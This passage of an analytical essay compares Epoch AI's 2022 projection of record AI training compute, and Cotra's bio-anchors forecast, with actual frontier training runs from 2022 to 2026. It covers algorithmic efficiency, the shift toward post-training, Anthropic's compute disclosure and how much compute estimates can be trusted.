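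Past gains may also have depended on growing compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed modern components from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the components they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They also compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one step at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

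Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold when they extrapolated to the compute of 2023. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributed 352-fold, and a better balance between model size and training data another 3.7-fold. Together, the two make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

This weakens the illustration in two ways. First, developers were already using transformers in 2020, so Cotra's anchors include that gain and it cannot lower them again. By these figures, all other gains together total only about tenfold. Second, if efficiency improves mainly because larger runs get more out of the same few inventions, slower growth in compute after 2030 would slow efficiency gains too. Adding a constant threefold gain to a projection of slowing compute growth would then overstate progress.

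The evidence for this is still thin. Ho points out that Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments at no more than about 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. They did not test better training data or post-training, the later stage that turns a trained network into an assistant or a reasoning model. Ho also notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he attributes much of this to better data. If he is right, efficiency could keep rising after compute growth slows.

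But some of the gains from data would not help anyone train the first transformative model. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which can cut the small model's training compute by a factor of 30 or more. Estimates of efficiency usually leave out the compute used for the larger model, which has to be trained first and must already have the ability being copied.

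Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) says the main error in Cotra's own forecast was its estimate of algorithmic progress. She expected efficiency to rise by about 30% a year, based mostly on one study of image classifiers, while Alexander puts the actual figure at 200%, or threefold. He reports that a later version of her model, rerun with Epoch AI's figures, predicts AI as capable as people in general by 2030. That is close to the illustration's 2032, but the two results are not independent because both use the threefold rate.

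Alexander only partly defends the anchors. He thinks the shortest horizon is already ruled out, because models can do most tasks that take people seconds. He also doubts that a model needs to learn from feedback over years, because people can split most long projects into shorter ones. That leaves horizons near the middle of Cotra's range, and he says keeping only those would barely change her forecast. But this supports the average of the anchors more than the reasoning behind any one of them, and he concedes that the average may have been good luck.

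Another objection, from the blogger Nostalgebraist, is that Cotra's model amounts to assuming that Moore's law will continue, since exponential growth eventually reaches any requirement. This applies more strongly to the 2022 projection, which needs five decades of growth to reach the highest anchor and doesn't include efficiency gains that would shorten that time. If efficiency tripled each year, training runs would reach most of the anchors before it mattered much whether Moore's law continued in the long run.

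## The projection against training runs from 2022 to 2026

Epoch AI's 2022 projection used data up to early 2022, and 2025 is the first date in its table. As far as outsiders can tell, five models have held the record for training compute since then.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Increase over previous record | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | | Published model size and amount of data |
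| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 8.4-fold | Hardware and training time |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.4-fold | Benchmark scores and hardware |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 9.2-fold | Hardware, training time and company statements |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 1.1-fold | Scaled up from Grok 3 |

The figures for GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Grok 3 come from Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models it believed had used at least 10^25 FLOP. PaLM's figure is the easiest to check because Google published the model's parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on. Training a network of its kind takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens give about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

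Epoch AI based its estimate for Grok 4 on what it knew about Grok 3's training, which was itself partly estimated. It made assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up that training and arrived at 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, costing $490 million. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the chips could have performed at most 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. A total of 5 × 10^26 would mean that they averaged 57% of their top speed, which is high for a large run. If they used 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, they would have needed only half that share. The estimate is plausible, but it is so close to Grok 3's that Grok 4 may not have set a record.

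An undated Epoch AI overview that links to data from July 2026 still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The overview may be slightly out of date, because the largest data centre it lists is smaller than the largest on Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard.

### Does "2025" mean January or December?

The projected median for 2025 was 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 95% interval from 2.1 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. The record for training compute rose tenfold during that year, so how well the projection fared depends on whether it refers to the start or the end of the year. The second half of the table below gives figures for early December 2026, interpolated between the published values for 2025 and 2030.

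| | Table years mean 1 January | Table years mean 31 December |
|---|---|---|
| Record on that date in 2025 | 5.0 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) |
| Record divided by projected median | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| Position in the 95% interval | Inside | 3.6 times the upper bound |
| Median for December 2026 | 9.3 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| 95% interval for December 2026 | 7 × 10^25 to 2.7 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^25 to 5.8 × 10^26 |
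| Grok 4 divided by that median | 0.5 | 1.9 |

The January reading fits the 2022 report better. In the report's table, the projection passes none of Cotra's anchors in 2030, but in the text it passes the first one around August 2030. These are consistent only if "2030" in the table means a point in the year before then.

On the January reading, the projection was slightly too high for 2025, but the error was well within its range of uncertainty. Grok 3 came out seven weeks later and used about five times the interpolated median compute for that date, nearly three times the upper bound. In July, Grok 4 still used 1.6 times the upper bound. On either reading, xAI's runs were above the projected range.

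No run larger than Grok 4 has become public in the 17 months since July 2025, and the projected median has kept rising. By December 2026, Grok 4 was inside the interval on both readings. On the January reading, the largest known run was inside the interval in January 2025, above it in July 2025 and inside it again in December 2026, so a comparison at any single date is weak evidence of the forecast's accuracy.

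The 2025 overshoot also depends on one company, xAI. Without its models, the highest estimate in the mid-2025 list is 1.5 × 10^26, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. That estimate, which Epoch AI labels speculative, is almost exactly at the projection's upper bound.

Grok 4 also roughly matches the lower bound for 2030, 5.1 × 10^26. The record for training compute cannot fall, so if the estimate for Grok 4 is right, the simulated paths that end below this level are already impossible.

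### Fourfold and fivefold growth

According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold, for a total increase of about 10,000-fold. The 2022 projection started from fourfold annual growth, the rate that Sevilla and colleagues had found among milestone systems. In its median forecast, growth slows to an average of 3.6-fold a year between 2025 and 2030. Compute would grow 590-fold over those five years under that forecast, compared with about 3,100-fold if it kept growing fivefold a year.

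But the fivefold figure describes the trend across frontier language models, not the growth of the largest run. Epoch AI counts a language model as frontier if it was among the five largest by compute when it came out, then fits a line through all such models. One huge run can raise the record tenfold but barely moves that line. If other developers then catch up, the line keeps rising even though the record has not changed.

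The record's growth rate depends heavily on the dates chosen. From PaLM to Grok 4, the record grew 200-fold in 3.3 years, or 5.1-fold a year. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, it grew 3.9-fold a year. If Grok 4 still held the record in December 2026, the rate since PaLM would fall to 3.1-fold a year. There are too few records to tell whether growth has matched the projection's fourfold rate or the dashboard's fivefold rate. The fitted trend is better evidence that growth among leading models has been somewhat faster than assumed in the projection, but it too relies on estimates for models whose developers publish little.

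### Why the largest run stopped being the best model

Until about 2024, the model with the most training compute was usually one of the best. OpenAI increased compute about 100-fold with each numbered generation of GPT. Epoch AI concluded in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 very likely broke this pattern. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5, and outperformed it on many useful tasks despite using less compute.

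The reason is how developers divide compute between pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, a network learns to predict large amounts of text. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for this stage as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make models reason through problems at length using reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. Tripling the compute for post-training then became at least as useful as tripling it for pretraining.

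In Epoch AI's illustration of the saving, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could reach the same performance with $20 million and $2 million, cutting the total about ninefold. The true saving is uncertain because the data are limited and estimates vary between benchmarks.

OpenAI could have applied the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but experiments on a large model take longer and use more compute. Collecting suitable post-training data also takes time. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been waiting for GPT-5 since 2023. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. Epoch AI inferred these reasons from OpenAI's situation, so its account is circumstantial.

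The fall in compute applies only to the final training run, which is what the 2022 projection covers. OpenAI probably increased its total spending on R&D compute from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and GPT-5 may well have taken more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

Data that Anthropic released in December 2026 also shows that a model's ability can improve without better pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compared models by their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a network predicts text before post-training. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post, gives figures for several OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The reasoning model o3 had a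 worse loss, 0.902, but scored 149. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. These comparisons show how much ability post-training can add to networks with similar loss, although loss is not a measure of compute.

Evaluators also did not find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, both smaller models, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements that its rivals had. Epoch AI estimates that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Fivefold annual growth would have led to about 56 times GPT-4's compute by the end of that period.

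Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining within eight months, and further increases would raise the total substantially. On this reasoning, GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, but laboratories usually keep training compute secret, so the prediction is hard to check.

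### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said people generally overestimate how much compute the company uses. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took much less. He acknowledged that publishing this had a competitive downside but thought the issue was important enough to justify it.

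The count includes post-training, which McCandlish confirmed in a follow-up message, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Without that clarification, the low figures might have covered only pretraining and left out a great deal of reinforcement learning. It is still unclear whether Anthropic's figure for a distilled model includes the compute of the larger model it learned from. Epoch AI raises this problem for training compute in general.

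"Most" also allows for important exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the statement would still be true if Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, including Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, had used more than 10^26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 too. He guessed that several earlier Opus models used less than that. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that the first Fable 5 model used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which would still be less than Grok 4 used.

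The projection's median for the time of the disclosure was between about 3 × 10^26 and 9 × 10^26 FLOP, depending on the date convention, so most of the year's Claude models were well below it. The projection concerns the largest run by any developer, so this does not contradict it. Even if the largest run were only 10^26 FLOP, it would fall inside the interpolated 95% interval under both date conventions.

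The disclosure is a bigger problem for anyone who uses the projection to forecast AI capabilities. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. According to 机器之心, Kaplan said that as AI makes research more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run. He still considered compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

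Other developers may not be able to do the same. McCandlish said Anthropic believed it trained models more efficiently than its competitors, although it could not see their data. His statement also supports Anthropic's recommendation, made since June 2026, of a 10^25 FLOP threshold for large developers, which is lower than the 10^26 that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use to define frontier models. The lower threshold would bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation, so self-interest is not an obvious explanation for his claim.

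The disclosure also casts some doubt on Epoch AI's 2025 forecast, which extrapolated from trends at the time and expected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. That number is harder to reach if one of the leading developers keeps most of its models below that threshold.

### How far the estimates can be trusted

Developers report few of these numbers. According to *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, with Hannah Ritchie and Esteban Ortiz-Ospina, Our World in Data, 2026), most compute figures for notable models are Epoch AI's indirect estimates, and these can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more. The projection's 95% interval for 2025 spans a factor of only 6.5. Grok 4's estimate is well above that interval, but if it were 30 times too high, the true value would be just below the interval.

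A factor of 30 presumably applies to the weakest estimates. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list contains 33 models and labels nine estimates high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. Eight models have no figure, including o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The high-precision group includes Grok 3 but neither GPT-4 nor Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

When developers reveal too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI often estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating scores to compute for models where it knows both, then uses the curve to estimate the new model's compute from its scores. To test the method, it left each model with known compute out of the fit in turn and estimated that model's compute from the others. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5. The method overestimated DeepSeek-V2's compute by a factor of 4.6.

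The method will also tend to overestimate the training compute of models from unusually efficient developers, because it infers a large run from good scores. Epoch AI did not apply it to reasoning models, whose scores may relate differently to compute, or to Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose better algorithms would probably have made the estimate too high. If Anthropic is as efficient as McCandlish believes, the method would also be unreliable for its models.

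Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4.5 imply different amounts of training compute. Its mid-2025 list gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, inferred from benchmarks. Epoch AI later wrote that GPT-4.5 probably cost slightly less than Grok 4, which cost about $500 million, but the worked example used $200 million for GPT-4.5's pretraining. At Grok 4's cost per operation, $200 million buys about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the listed figure. The gap is larger if the cost was closer to $500 million. This uncertainty affects any claim about GPT-4.5's place on the trend, but not the comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

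Even an accurate developer could report different totals for the same run. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic, but after the disclosure he thought 16-bit training was more likely. An H100 performs half as many 16-bit operations as 8-bit ones in the same time, so published totals are comparable only if developers say which kind they counted.

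The 2025 comparison depends most on the estimates for xAI's models. Grok 4's compute would have to be less than 28% of the published figure to fall inside the interval on the December reading, and an error of that size is possible. The estimate for Grok 4 started from Grok 3, so the two could easily be wrong together. The record for 2026 could instead be too low, because a larger run may already have taken place without anyone outside the company knowing its size.

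### What the 2030 projection now requires

The median projection for 2030 is 4.7 × 10^28 FLOP, about 94 times the training compute of Grok 4. Measured from Grok 4's release, record training compute would have to grow 2.8-fold a year to reach that level by January 2030, or 2.3-fold a year to reach it by that December. Both rates are well below the recent trend. If Grok 4 still held the record in December 2026, the required growth from then on would be 4.4-fold a year for January 2030 or 3.1-fold for December. Developers have achieved such rates before, and the projected compute is less than a quarter of that of the largest run Epoch AI judged physically feasible by 2030.

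RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) will provide an earlier test. It asks forecasters whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP, twice Grok 4's compute, before June 2027. The projection's median reaches this level at the end of December 2026 on the January reading and a year later on the December reading, so the two readings imply opposite answers.

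A model must be released by 31 May 2027 to count, so a large run that takes place before then will not count if its developer has not released the model by that date. A statement by the developer takes precedence over an estimate by Epoch AI, but even an estimate that Epoch AI considers speculative can settle the question.

Anthropic's next large run is one candidate. 机器之心 reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. In his reply to backslashN, Nesov expected this run to begin in January 2027 and guessed that it would use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Even if he is right about the size, Anthropic would have less than five months to pretrain, post-train and release the model.
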